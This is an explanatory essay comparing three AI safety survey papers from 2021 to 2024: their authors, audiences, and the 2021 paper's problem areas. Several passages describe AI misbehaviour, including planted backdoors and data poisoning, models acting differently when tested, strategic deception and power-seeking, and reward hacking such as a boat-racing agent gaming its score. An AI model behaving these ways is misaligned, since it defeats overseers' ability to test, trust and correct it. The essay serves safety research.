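# Three surveys of open problems in machine learning safety and language model alignment, 2021–2024

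## What the three papers are

Machine learning safety is the study of how machine learning systems can cause harm and what their builders can do to prevent it. In each of the three papers, researchers described problems they considered unsolved and proposed work on them. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, covers machine learning in general. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Casper, Davies and colleagues, examines a single training method, which by then had become the usual way to prepare chatbots for release. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), by Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, takes a broad view of large language models, the systems behind those chatbots.

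The 2021 paper has four authors and circulated as a preprint, a paper that its authors post online without waiting for a journal. The 2023 and 2024 papers are large collaborations, with 32 and 42 authors, and both went through peer review at the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR).

| | 2021 paper | 2023 paper | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Unsolved Problems in ML Safety | Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback | Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models |
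| First posted | September 2021 | July 2023 | April 2024 |
| Venue | Preprint, last revised June 2022 | TMLR, December 2023 | TMLR, September 2024 |
| Authors | 4 | 32 | 42 |
| Size | About 13 pages before the references | A survey of over 250 papers | About 100 pages before the references |
| Question | Which technical safety problems should machine learning researchers work on? | Where does training on human feedback fail, and which failures could a better version of it fix? | What stands in the way of showing that large language models are aligned and safe? |

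### Basic terms

Machine learning (ML) is a way of building software by fitting it to data instead of writing out its rules. Engineers set up a model with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure changes them until the model does well on examples. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a model made of layers of simple connected units. Developers first train it on large amounts of text to predict what comes next (pretraining). They then adjust the same parameters with a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of material so that the model follows instructions (finetuning).

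Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a form of finetuning in which people judge samples of a model's output and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgments. Developers then train the first model, called the policy, to produce outputs the reward model scores highly. According to Casper and colleagues, RLHF is attractive because people can often recognise good behaviour more easily than they can demonstrate it or write a formula for it. They cite GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat as models whose developers relied on RLHF.

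A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. Many of the proposals in the three papers are in effect requests for new benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, want a continually updated set of tests that screens models for hazardous abilities, such as running malicious code that a user supplies.

"Alignment" is the most awkward of the terms because the papers use it differently. Anwar and colleagues call a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends. An aligned system may still fail for lack of ability, and a developer with harmful aims could use alignment to make a system more dangerous. Anwar and colleagues therefore use a separate word, "safe", for a system that is unlikely to contribute to unplanned and undesirable harms. They use "assurance" for any way of providing evidence that a system is safe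 or aligned, whether from tests, an understanding of the model's inner workings or the developer's conduct.

Hendrycks and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly, to mean building objectives that represent human values and optimising those objectives safely. They include the problem that the companies choosing a system's goals may not solely pursue the public interest. A model that faithfully carries out its developer's harmful plan would therefore be aligned in the 2024 paper's sense but misaligned in the 2021 paper's. The 2024 paper also covers the choice of goals, but under questions of value and governance rather than alignment.

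### What a survey of open problems does

An ordinary literature review tries to cover the published work on a question and explain how the results fit together. An open-problems survey draws on much of the same work to identify what is missing, select the gaps that seem worth filling, and suggest how to begin. Most of its contribution is this selection, which is a matter of judgment, so two competent groups can read the same literature and produce different lists.

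The three groups chose problems by different rules. Hendrycks and colleagues took problems that they considered unsolved and ready for research, and gave each one a "motivation" and a set of "directions". They say the list is not exhaustive, and they leave out privacy, fairness and AI policy, although they support work on all three. Casper and colleagues went through the steps of RLHF and sorted the problems into two kinds. They call a problem tractable if better RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. They concede that the line between the two is not sharp.

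Anwar and colleagues included a challenge only if assuring the safety of LLMs would be very hard without overcoming it. They prioritized challenges that were unambiguous, ready for research and relevant to current or forthcoming models. The paper contains 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, each roughly the size of a doctoral or other graduate thesis, and is intended mainly for junior researchers looking for a topic. They describe it as the most comprehensive treatment of its subject to date, but also say they did not attempt a comprehensive survey of any single area. These statements are compatible if the first refers to the range of problems and the second to the literature on each.

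The team behind the 2023 paper announced it on the forum LessWrong in a post titled *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*. A commenter replied that several key citations were missing, and the team agreed to consider adding them.

The intended audience also shaped the selection. In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that he and his colleagues had written the 2021 paper for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe). The post then covered many of the same research areas and gave existential risk as the reason to pursue them. The 2021 paper's limited discussion of existential risk is therefore poor evidence of what its authors were worried about.

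### The 2016 predecessor

Hendrycks and colleagues present their list as a revised and expanded successor to the one in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote both papers. The 2016 paper is about accidents, meaning cases where a designer had an objective in mind and the system built and deployed for it produced harmful and unexpected results. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrated each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

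Sometimes the designer has written down the wrong objective. This can lead to *negative side effects*, as when the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, or to *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on a measure while defeating the measure's purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess could switch off its cameras. The problem of *scalable oversight* arises when the designer can recognise the right behaviour but checking it often is impractical. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and set aside stray phones, but it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything. Even when the objective is correct, the learning process may go wrong. *Safe exploration* concerns avoiding harmful experiments, so that the robot can try out mopping strategies without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. *Robustness to distributional shift* concerns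 conditions unlike those of training, for example when habits learned in an office prove dangerous on a factory floor.

The discussion of side effects shows how such a paper proceeds. Suppose a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. It will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a real environment contains too many such things to list, so Amodei and colleagues look for a general penalty on changing the environment. The naive version penalises the distance between the room's present state and its initial state. That gives the robot a reason to resist every change, including changes that people make. A more careful version compares the future that follows from the robot's behaviour with the future that would have followed if the robot had stood still, which isolates the changes the robot causes.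 But standing still can also do harm, since a robot that stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

They also consider penalising *empowerment*, a measure of the agent's potential influence. Formally, it is the maximum mutual information between the agent's possible future actions and its future state. More loosely, it is how precisely the agent can control what happens next. They point out that a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses adds at most one bit of empowerment, however large the damage, because it offers only a choice between two options. A penalty could even lead the agent to destroy a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later. The discussion provides a defined problem, several attempts with known faults, and suggestions for experiments, but no solution.

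Amodei and colleagues chose this style because public debate about AI accidents had concentrated on extreme scenarios involving superintelligent machines, which they thought led to needless speculation. They argued that researchers could study the same difficulties in the ML systems of the time, and that the difficulties would grow as systems became more autonomous and worked in more complex environments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) offers some support for the categories. It puts the literature behind the 2016 list at 170 papers, matches three of the five problems to a real-world case each, and then looks at what the existing frameworks miss. Because the cases were chosen to fit, they can show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

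Much of the 2016 list reappears in the later ones, sometimes under other names. Hendrycks and colleagues trace their work on robustness and part of their work on alignment back to it, and treat reward hacking as "proxy gaming". They add problems that had become apparent since, including abilities that emerge unexpectedly in large models and hazards in the setting where people use a system. Casper and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for the idea of scalable oversight and apply that idea to the people who rate chatbot answers. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge the earlier agendas but argue that LLMs mark a paradigm shift and bring challenges that those agendas do not discuss. Their argument has some merit, since the 2016 paper concentrates on reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error, and on supervised learning systems, which learn from labelled examples. It does not consider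 models that pick up a new task from a few examples in their instructions, without any change to their parameters.

### Versions and peer review

The 2021 paper was released on 28 September 2021 and revised four times, on 30 October and 25 December 2021 and on 29 April and 16 June 2022. The fourth problem area is called "systemic safety" in the fifth and final version but "external safety" in early copies, so it helps to check which version a quotation comes from. Hendrycks (2021) introduced the paper to a wider readership on 26 October 2021 in *Unsolved ML safety problems*, a preview that left out this fourth area.

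The 2023 paper appeared as a preprint in July 2023, and ETH Zurich's publication record dates the journal version to December. TMLR gave it a *Survey Certification*, which, according to TMLR's *Accepted papers*, goes to accepted surveys that are exceptionally thorough or insightful. It was also a poster at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The 2024 paper appeared as a preprint in April 2024, and the journal record shows that it was accepted on 2 September and published on 17 September.

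Before TMLR accepts a paper, other researchers review it through the public website OpenReview. The review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers are not supposed to know each other's names. The 2023 and 2024 papers were both online under their authors' names well before publication, so the blinding can only have been partial. TMLR puts technical correctness ahead of subjective significance. Acceptance is therefore a reason to trust the two papers' descriptions of existing research, but a much weaker reason to think they cover the right problems.

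## Who wrote them and how the work was organised

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, the earliest of the three papers, has four authors. Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt listed the University of California, Berkeley, as their affiliation, Nicholas Carlini listed Google, and John Schulman listed OpenAI. Google and OpenAI are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general AI models. Nobody on the two later papers listed an affiliation with a frontier developer.

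| | 2021 paper | 2023 paper | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at universities | 2 | 29, at 12 universities | 39, at 21 universities |
| Authors at frontier developers | 2 (Google, OpenAI) | None | None |
| Other authors | None | 3 (Apollo Research, EffiSciences, one independent) | 3 (two at the Centre for the Governance of AI, one at Modulo Research) |
| Largest groups | UC Berkeley (2) | MIT (8), UC Berkeley (4), Cambridge (4) | Cambridge (6), Oxford (6), UC Berkeley (4) |
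| Lead authors | Roles not given | 2, with equal credit | 1 |
| Advisers | Roles not given | 5 | 16 |

The affiliations are those printed on the papers, so they show where people worked at the time. UC Berkeley is the only institution on all three bylines. More than a third of the 2023 authors were at MIT or Harvard, and Casper and colleagues credit two campus groups, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment, with helping the work progress. Two university authors on the 2024 paper also listed research institutes, Yoshua Bengio at Mila in Montreal and Yejin Choi at the Allen Institute for AI.

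Anwar and colleagues describe their team as diverse, which is fair in terms of disciplines. According to BuzzRobot's *What makes LLM alignment and safety challenging?*, a notice for an online talk by Usman Anwar, he led the work and more than 35 co-authors came from natural language processing, machine learning, AI safety and AI ethics. The byline also includes an economist, Anton Korinek, and a legal scholar, Lilian Edwards. The team is less diverse geographically. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their governance chapter leans towards the United States, Europe and China, and all but two of the authors, who were in Canada, worked in one of those places.

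### Division of labour

In remarks for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, Hendrycks recalled that he had started brainstorming the 2021 paper's content five years earlier. He thought the paper had needed all of that time. He said a version from the previous autumn would have been far more confused, because it took about a year to reorient after GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He warned that it may be too hasty to write this kind of document shortly after a paradigm shift.

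The other two papers were quick by that standard, appearing about 8 and 17 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The 2023 paper's speed is easy to defend, since the version of RLHF it examines dates from 2017 and researchers had had years to find its faults. The 2024 paper's speed is harder to defend, since Anwar and colleagues accept that work on improving LLM performance may solve some of their challenges as a side effect, and that others may change form and leave the suggested research out of date.

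Hendrycks also said that when he asked for comments, well-informed readers often made opposite suggestions. Some thought that certain problems in the alignment section were unimportant, while others considered them the most critical. He and his co-authors responded by trying to include most research directions. The list is therefore closer to a collection of proposals from informed people than to a set of priorities they shared.

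Stephen Casper and Xander Davies share first authorship of the 2023 paper, and the contribution statement lists them as the central writers and organisers. It credits 25 people with writing and planning and five with advising, but does not specify who wrote which part. One of the 25, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of EffiSciences, had already published a long critique of RLHF online, and the team paid particular attention to it when designing the survey.

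Anwar and colleagues use marks beside their names to show roles. Anwar is listed first, alone on his line. Fourteen people are marked as major contributors and 16 as advisers, which leaves 11 with no mark. David Krueger, one of the advisers, is listed last, where machine learning papers usually put the senior researcher behind a project. The paper's structure would have made the writing easy to divide, because the 18 challenges are self-contained and can be read in any order.

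Without the advisers, the two papers have almost the same number of authors, 27 in 2023 and 26 in 2024. The 2024 paper's byline is longer only because of its advisers, who include some of its best-known names, such as Bengio. Its length is not evidence that all 42 people drafted the text or that each would defend all of its 200 or more research questions. An adviser's influence was not necessarily small, though. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI is marked as an adviser, and the governance chapter cites at least six works that he wrote or co-wrote. This is only a hint about who shaped the chapter, since anyone writing on the subject at the time would probably have cited some of the same work.

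Companies could still have influenced the papers without company authors through comments on drafts. Casper and colleagues thank seven readers without giving their employers. Two of them, Sam Bowman and Ethan Perez, had already co-written *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) with a large group that included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, so the draft did reach people who had worked closely with a frontier developer. Anwar and colleagues thank ten people for discussing the idea and early outlines, including Carlini, and 19 more for commenting on the draft, including Hendrycks. Half of the 2021 team therefore had some input into the 2024 paper. In their acknowledgements, neither group attributes a change to the journal's reviewers.

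### The people on both large papers

Seven people signed both the 2023 and the 2024 paper, each with the same affiliation on both.

| Author | Affiliation | Role in the 2023 paper | Role in the 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usman Anwar | University of Cambridge | Contributor | Lead author |
| Stephen Casper | MIT | Joint lead author | Major contributor |
| Peter Hase | University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill | Contributor | Major contributor |
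| Tomasz Korbak | University of Sussex | Contributor | Author without a mark |
| David Krueger | University of Cambridge | Adviser | Adviser |
| Lauro Langosco | University of Cambridge | Contributor | Author without a mark |
| Javier Rando | ETH Zurich | Contributor | Major contributor |

Anwar and Casper each worked on the paper that the other led. Cambridge is the strongest link between the teams. Four Cambridge researchers co-wrote the 2023 paper. Three of them also co-wrote the 2024 paper, in which Anwar and colleagues thank the fourth, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, for comments.

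The acknowledgements show further overlap between the papers. Alan Chan and Gabriel Recchia commented on the 2023 paper before becoming authors of the 2024 one. Bowman and Robert Kirk gave feedback on both papers. Florian Tramèr, an adviser on the 2024 paper, had commented on the 2021 paper. Some of these people had also published together before. Casper and colleagues cite *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), whose authors include four of their own team (Krueger, Langosco, Krasheninnikov and Micah Carroll) and two people who later joined the 2024 paper (Chan and Tegan Maharaj).

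This looks like a small research community whose members regularly read and join each other's projects, as is common in a young field. One advantage is that the people planning the 2024 paper already knew from experience how to run a survey of this size. But the overlap also makes agreement between the 2023 and 2024 papers weaker evidence. The seven people on both papers make up only about a fifth of the 2023 byline and a sixth of the 2024 byline, yet four of them are among the 15 people who led or made major contributions to the 2024 paper. If both papers call the same problem serious, that is stronger evidence than one team's opinion but weaker than two independent opinions. The 2021 paper shares no authors with the others, so its agreement with them counts for somewhat more.

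### Intended readers

All three groups wanted to recruit researchers or change what existing ones worked on, but they approached different people. Hendrycks was the most open about his strategy. He argued that the problems in the 2021 paper would need thousands of researchers, far more than the effective altruism community could supply. This movement looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of the people worried about catastrophic AI risk belonged to it. He wanted more than a third of the machine learning research community to work on safety and the wider field to take AI at least as seriously as the safety of nuclear power plants. He preferred to attract researchers with interesting problems and professional prestige rather than philosophical arguments about alignment. He also thought that researchers who would not address existing risks would be even harder to interest in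 unprecedented ones.

This strategy affected the wording. Hendrycks said the authors avoided the phrase "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with human-level ability across most tasks) because most academics and many industry researchers would not consider research tied exclusively to it. They left existential risk implicit, hinted at it, or wrote of a "permanent catastrophe". They also covered deep learning in general (the use of many-layered neural networks) as well as reinforcement learning, because most machine learning researchers worked on areas such as text and images and did not use reinforcement learning.

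The later post that Hendrycks co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum shows how much this changed the presentation. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* recommends research on honest models because people can supervise a system better when its outputs accurately represent what it knows. The post makes the more alarming argument that a model capable of strategic deception could hide its plans until people could no longer stop it. The paper mentions power-seeking only in part of one sentence in its discussion of unintended consequences, whereas the post's list begins with a full section on training models to avoid gaining more power than they need.

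Leaving out the more alarming reason made the paper easier for its audience to accept, but it may also have made the problems look easier to solve. A method that helps a supervisor spot an overconfident answer would address the paper's stated reason for wanting honest models, even though it might do nothing about a model that was deliberately hiding something.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* gives academics a reason to think their work could influence companies. It argues that a strong research community can lower the cost of building safe systems, which reduces the pressure on companies to take shortcuts. Regulators could then set higher and more practical standards, because usable safety methods would already exist.

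Casper and colleagues wrote for people closer to the technology. They aimed to establish "common knowledge for industry practitioners" and to identify questions for further research. In its technical sense, common knowledge is something everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. According to the paper, research and product teams were already aware of many of RLHF's shortcomings, but little public work had set them out systematically. A published list lets an engineer refer to a recognised problem without first having to show that it exists. Casper and colleagues also called on policymakers to invest in this work, and they ended by urging developers to help solve the problems and to be open about their safety methods.

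Anwar and colleagues wrote the 2024 paper mainly for technical researchers in machine learning and natural language processing, especially junior ones. They say that anyone with a first-year graduate student's knowledge should be able to follow the technical chapters, and they aim the chapter on society and governance at a wider audience. Like Hendrycks, they try to attract people who are not already concerned about safety by pointing out that many of the problems are scientifically interesting in their own right.

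The success of LLMs had led many academics to think that important research now required resources only companies had. Anwar and colleagues wrote partly to rebut this view and argue that university researchers can still contribute a good deal to alignment and safety. They cite two papers with similar aims. In *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues use historical analogies to argue that the gap in resources is temporary, and that evaluation and data are still the main bottlenecks. In *A PhD Student's Perspective on Research in NLP* (2023), Ignat, Jin and colleagues identify areas of language research that few people are working on. The argument is stronger for some problems than others. Designing a more careful test takes more ingenuity than computing power, but studying how a problem changes as models grow requires access to large models.

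### Writing from outside the companies

Anwar and colleagues present their academic authorship as an advantage. They argue that the safety agendas leading LLM companies had published lacked diversity and focused on the research each company was promoting. University researchers have no product to defend, and the two large papers criticise companies by name. Casper and colleagues cite reporting that OpenAI paid Kenyan workers less than two dollars an hour for emotionally demanding work. They also predict that costs will push companies to cut corners in collecting feedback, for instance by taking free data from users. Anwar and colleagues warn that lobbying could produce regulatory capture, in which rules serve the industry they are supposed to control. They add that, without outside analysis, it was unclear whether the companies' voluntary safety policies set adequate standards.

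Two of the 2021 authors worked at Google and OpenAI, but their paper makes some of the same general criticisms. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* argues that competition may lead companies to neglect safety and that lobbying may obstruct regulation. Its main example is Boeing, which took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Comparing the surveys cannot show whether the authors' employers influenced the choice of an aircraft manufacturer, because the 2021 paper also left AI policy outside its scope and came out before chatbots had become a mass product that critics could examine.

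Outsiders lack access to unpublished information about training, which can limit what they are able to conclude. In the 2023 paper, Casper and colleagues describe research which found that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF. They suspect that the selection of human raters played a part, because OpenAI had reported choosing raters who agreed with its researchers' judgments, but they can't establish the exact cause. Someone with OpenAI's records could look for the effect directly by comparing the ratings of different groups. Casper and colleagues could raise the possibility only because OpenAI had chosen to describe its raters. Their proposals for company disclosure are partly a response to this kind of problem.

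Anwar and colleagues write that most of the knowledge about responsible LLM development is held within AI companies, so government bodies and standard-setting organisations may depend on those companies to share it. If the companies share little, the standards are likely to be poor.

A university post does not guarantee independence either. Anwar and colleagues cite *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, for the claim that the large majority of AI researchers have received funding from big technology companies. They think the cost of LLM research may increase this dependence, and they include how corporate power influences academia among their research questions. Other funders may also have their own priorities. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* discloses that Hendrycks held fellowships from the US National Science Foundation and from Open Philanthropy,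 a private grantmaker that has been a major supporter of AI safety research.

People in academia and industry often work together. Carlini, who was at Google when he co-wrote the 2021 paper, was also the first author of *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023). Two of his co-authors on that paper, Tramèr and Daniel Paleka, later worked on the 2024 paper. The appendix to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* recommends such links and proposes safety-focused alliances among academia, industry and government. Adding company employees to the large surveys would probably have improved their account of how developers train models, but the surveys might not have been able to publish more of that information, since employees generally need their company's permission to publish confidential details.

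## The 2021 paper: four kinds of safety problem

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* divides technical safety work into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. An appendix explains the division with the example of a wet floor. Hendrycks and colleagues define a hazard as something with the potential to cause harm, and the risk from it as a product:

risk = how common the hazard is × how exposed people are to it × how much harm it does them

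Systemic safety reduces hazards in the system's surroundings, like a fan that makes the hazard less common by drying the floor. Monitoring reduces exposure to hazards, as a warning sign does. Robustness corresponds to the sturdiness of a young adult, who will probably be hurt less by a slip than an elderly person would. Alignment has no counterpart in the example, but it aims to make the system itself less hazardous, as a non-slip floor would be.

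| Area | Aim | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand hazards | Rare and extreme events; adversaries |
| Monitoring | Identify hazards | Anomaly detection; calibrated and honest outputs; backdoors and unexpected capabilities |
| Alignment | Make the system's own objectives less hazardous | Objectives that are hard to specify, hard to optimise or easy to game; unintended consequences |
| Systemic safety | Reduce hazards in the setting where people use the system | Machine learning for cyber defence; better forecasts and decisions |

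Hendrycks and colleagues focused on cases where more capable systems could be less safe, and on problems likely to get harder during the 2020s. Errors that disappear as models improve fall outside that focus, even if they cause serious harm in the meantime.

### The case for starting early

Engineers determine much of a system's safety early in its design. Once other parts depend on an unsafe choice, it becomes hard to change. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the Internet, which was built as an academic tool without security in mind. After decades of patches, its defences are still incomplete and increasingly complex. They also write that F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller, in a report for the US Department of Defense, observed that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions occur early in development.

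The figure is less certain than it looks. Frola and Miller's 1984 report is about buying aircraft. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite Nancy Leveson's safety engineering book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), which gives a range of 70 to 80 percent and places these decisions in early concept development, before a detailed design exists. Leveson writes only that Frola and Miller "claim" this, and does not explain how they counted. *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) cites the same report for a figure of 80 percent. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) gives 70 to 90 percent, but for a longer period, from concept development through requirements to architectural design. All these sources treat early decisions as very important, but they differ on the number and on what "early" means, and any count depends on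 which decisions are called critical.

Tan, Otto and Wood (2017) measured the effect on cost more carefully in *Relative impact of early versus late design decisions in systems development*, which studied drone development at a large aerospace company over several years. They used project documents to trace each requirement the design had failed to meet to its root cause, and estimated the cost from the corrective work. Decisions made before design freeze, when the company finalises the design, accounted for 86% of the total expected programme cost. Decisions made before concept freeze, an earlier milestone, accounted for only 34%. If costs are any guide, the 75% figure is plausible when "early" means before design freeze, but much too high when it means the concept stage, as it does in Leveson's version. Safety decisions may follow a different pattern, and the study covered only one company.

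An aircraft programme also differs from a field of research. Frola and Miller's claim concerns the development of a single system, but Hendrycks and colleagues apply it to machine learning as a whole, where developers replace their models often and can change course with each one. The argument is therefore weak for any particular model and stronger for whatever successive models share, such as training methods, software and professional habits. The Internet is a better analogy than an aircraft because it too is something that many later products depend on.

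In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson also warns that the work of safety engineers is almost certain to be a poor investment when a company separates them from the engineers designing the system. Early safety research by academics could be a poor investment too if the companies training the models do not use it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue against waiting because experts can miss errors for years. In the nineteenth century, Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof passed peer review, and nobody found the flaw for years. A safety method that looks sound on publication may need similarly long scrutiny before anyone relies on it.

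Existing software safety methods are only a partial substitute. A programmer can read a conventional program, isolate the faulty module and correct it. A neural network's behaviour comes from its parameters, with no separate modules to inspect and no short patch that removes a class of errors. Testing particular cases gives limited information about the untested ones. Leveson describes a similar break between older machinery and software. Engineers used to rely heavily on redundancy, such as a spare pump, but this does little for software because two copies of a program contain the same mistake.

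Competition can make all of this worse, as with Boeing's shortcuts on the 737 MAX. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect regulation to compensate in time, because governments almost always adopt robust safety rules only after a catastrophe and may fear falling behind other countries.

### Robustness

A robust system keeps working when conditions become extreme or someone attacks it. During the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements and set off a feedback loop that wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

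Rare situations are hard to prepare for because there are so many kinds. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of stop signs, which can be tilted, partly hidden or shown on an LED display. A driver should ignore some stop signs, such as one on a shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each case is unusual, but a car that drives far enough will keep meeting such cases, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that matching human performance would not be enough, because the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic showed how badly groups of people handle rare events.

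They propose harder tests, in which conditions change enough to cause a steep drop in accuracy. Some would use simulated data. Others would place a system in an environment where random shocks permanently alter what follows, or where the system's own outputs change the conditions it faces. They also want tests for "competent errors", in which a system skilfully does the wrong thing. For example, an assistant might know how to book a flight with a credit card but pick the wrong destination. All these tests are unavoidably limited, because a benchmark can contain only events that somebody thought of or a simulator happened to produce.

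Adversarial robustness concerns deliberate attacks. Researchers usually start with an input x, such as a photograph, that a classifier labels correctly. An attacker may add a change δ whose size is within a limit, written ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, and succeeds if the classifier mislabels x + δ. The value of p determines how size is measured. With p = ∞, for example, the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. This definition is popular because it gives researchers a precise goal, and for some systems they can prove that no attack within the limit will succeed.

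Real attackers have no reason to respect the limit. A malicious program has to run and escape detection, but it doesn't have to closely resemble a harmless one. Someone trying to get past a copyright filter can rotate the image. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend work on visible changes and on attacks that the defender did not foresee. They also note that the standard problem can be unfair to defenders. Many attacks assume complete access to the network, but an outsider may only be able to submit inputs and see the answers. A defence for a self-driving car could also look for inconsistencies between the images from its several cameras.

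### Monitoring

Monitoring is meant to alert the people responsible for a system when something is going wrong. Its simplest tool is an anomaly detector, which flags unusual inputs or behaviour. Hendrycks and colleagues follow the example of nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where organisations run dangerous systems with relatively few catastrophes. A detector for such an organisation must catch most real problems and raise few false alarms, because operators will stop paying attention if there are too many.

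The second requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose one in 10,000 requests to a chatbot is malicious, and a detector catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it will catch 99 of the 100 malicious ones and flag 9,999 harmless ones, or about a hundred false alarms for each real one. In 2021, detectors for large images could not reliably recognise even random noise as abnormal if they had never seen it before. Hendrycks and colleagues want detectors that also help explain where an anomaly came from and whether it is dangerous, which would make false alarms quicker to dismiss.

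Operators also need to know when to trust a model's answer. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen:

P(event happens | model's forecast is p) = p

When a perfectly calibrated model forecasts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. If it rains on only half of those days, the model is overconfident, and people who rely on it will be wrong more often than they expect. A calibrated model can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a model that forecasts 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone tell which days are more likely to be dry.

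Keeping a model calibrated is harder when the data differ from its training data, which is also when an operator most needs a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that models could express their uncertainty in words and make it conditional. A model might give event A a 60% chance if event B occurs and a 25% chance if it does not. Readers can then combine these figures with their own estimate for B. A reader who gives B a 40% chance would get an overall probability for A of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 39%.

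Honesty differs from accuracy because a model can sincerely be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues ask that models assert only what they believe. They report that the language models of the time invented fluent explanations, changed them when asked again, and sometimes gave worse answers than they could have. One proposed test is to look for contradictions, on the grounds that an inconsistent model cannot be asserting only what it believes. But people hold inconsistent beliefs without lying, and a language model may have no settled belief on a question at all, so contradictions alone cannot show that a model is dishonest, though they do show that it is unreliable.

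A backdoor is a hidden flaw that an attacker plants during training. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. For example, a face recognition system at a building's entrance might admit anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. The attacker does not need access to the developer's computers, because developers collect training data from public websites, and uploading a few carefully made images or pieces of code there may be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues propose contests in which some researchers plant backdoors and others try to find them, which would also test methods for finding other hidden behaviour.

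#### Screening for hazardous capabilities

Models can also have abilities their developers did not expect. The larger versions of GPT-3 learned arithmetic although nobody had set out to teach it. Users of a released image model found that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" (a video game engine) to a request markedly improved its pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that large research groups begin scanning models for many possible abilities, giving priority to those that could create or reduce hazards, such as writing convincing but false text on any subject.

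A model that completes a dangerous task in such a screen has the ability. A failure is weaker evidence, because the testers may not have found the right request, as the developers of the picture model had not. Hendrycks and colleagues propose two ways to make a negative result more reliable. Researchers could try to predict a model's abilities from its parameters alone. They could also plant a known ability in a model and see whether the screen finds it, much as an airport might send a dummy weapon through its scanners. The planted ability has to be about as hard to find as a naturally acquired one, or the test will overstate how well the screen works.

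A model could also behave differently when it is being tested. Hendrycks and colleagues mention Volkswagen's cars, which the company designed to get past emissions checks, and simulated organisms that evolved to detect when researchers were monitoring them and "play dead" until the monitoring ended. The organisms evolved this behaviour without any intention to deceive, because selection favoured those that passed, and training could have the same effect on a model. It is similarly hard to confirm that a dangerous ability has been removed, since a model that seems to have lost it may only have become harder to prompt into using it.

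### Alignment

Developers train a system to raise a score, called its objective. The score is usually a proxy for what people want, such as wellbeing or good judgment, because these things are hard to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish four ways the proxy can go wrong.

The measure a system is trained on may leave out what matters. Companies can easily count clicks and hours watched, but recommender systems trained on these numbers can work against their users' wellbeing. The proposed research, value learning, would build better measures. For example, a model might learn to predict what people find pleasant, or to tell a clear-cut moral question from a contentious one.

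Even a good description of human values may be hard to act on. Actions that improve a person's wellbeing today often reduce it later, so testing would be slow because a developer would have to judge a system over a long period. A system may also break a large objective into smaller goals and pursue one of them at the expense of the whole.

A proxy may stop tracking the intended goal when a system optimizes it strongly, a problem Hendrycks and colleagues call proxy gaming. Their best-known example, which they identify as a story, is about a governor of Delhi who offered a bounty for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. They also describe a program that played a boat racing game and earned a high score without finishing the race, by going the wrong way, catching fire and running into other boats.

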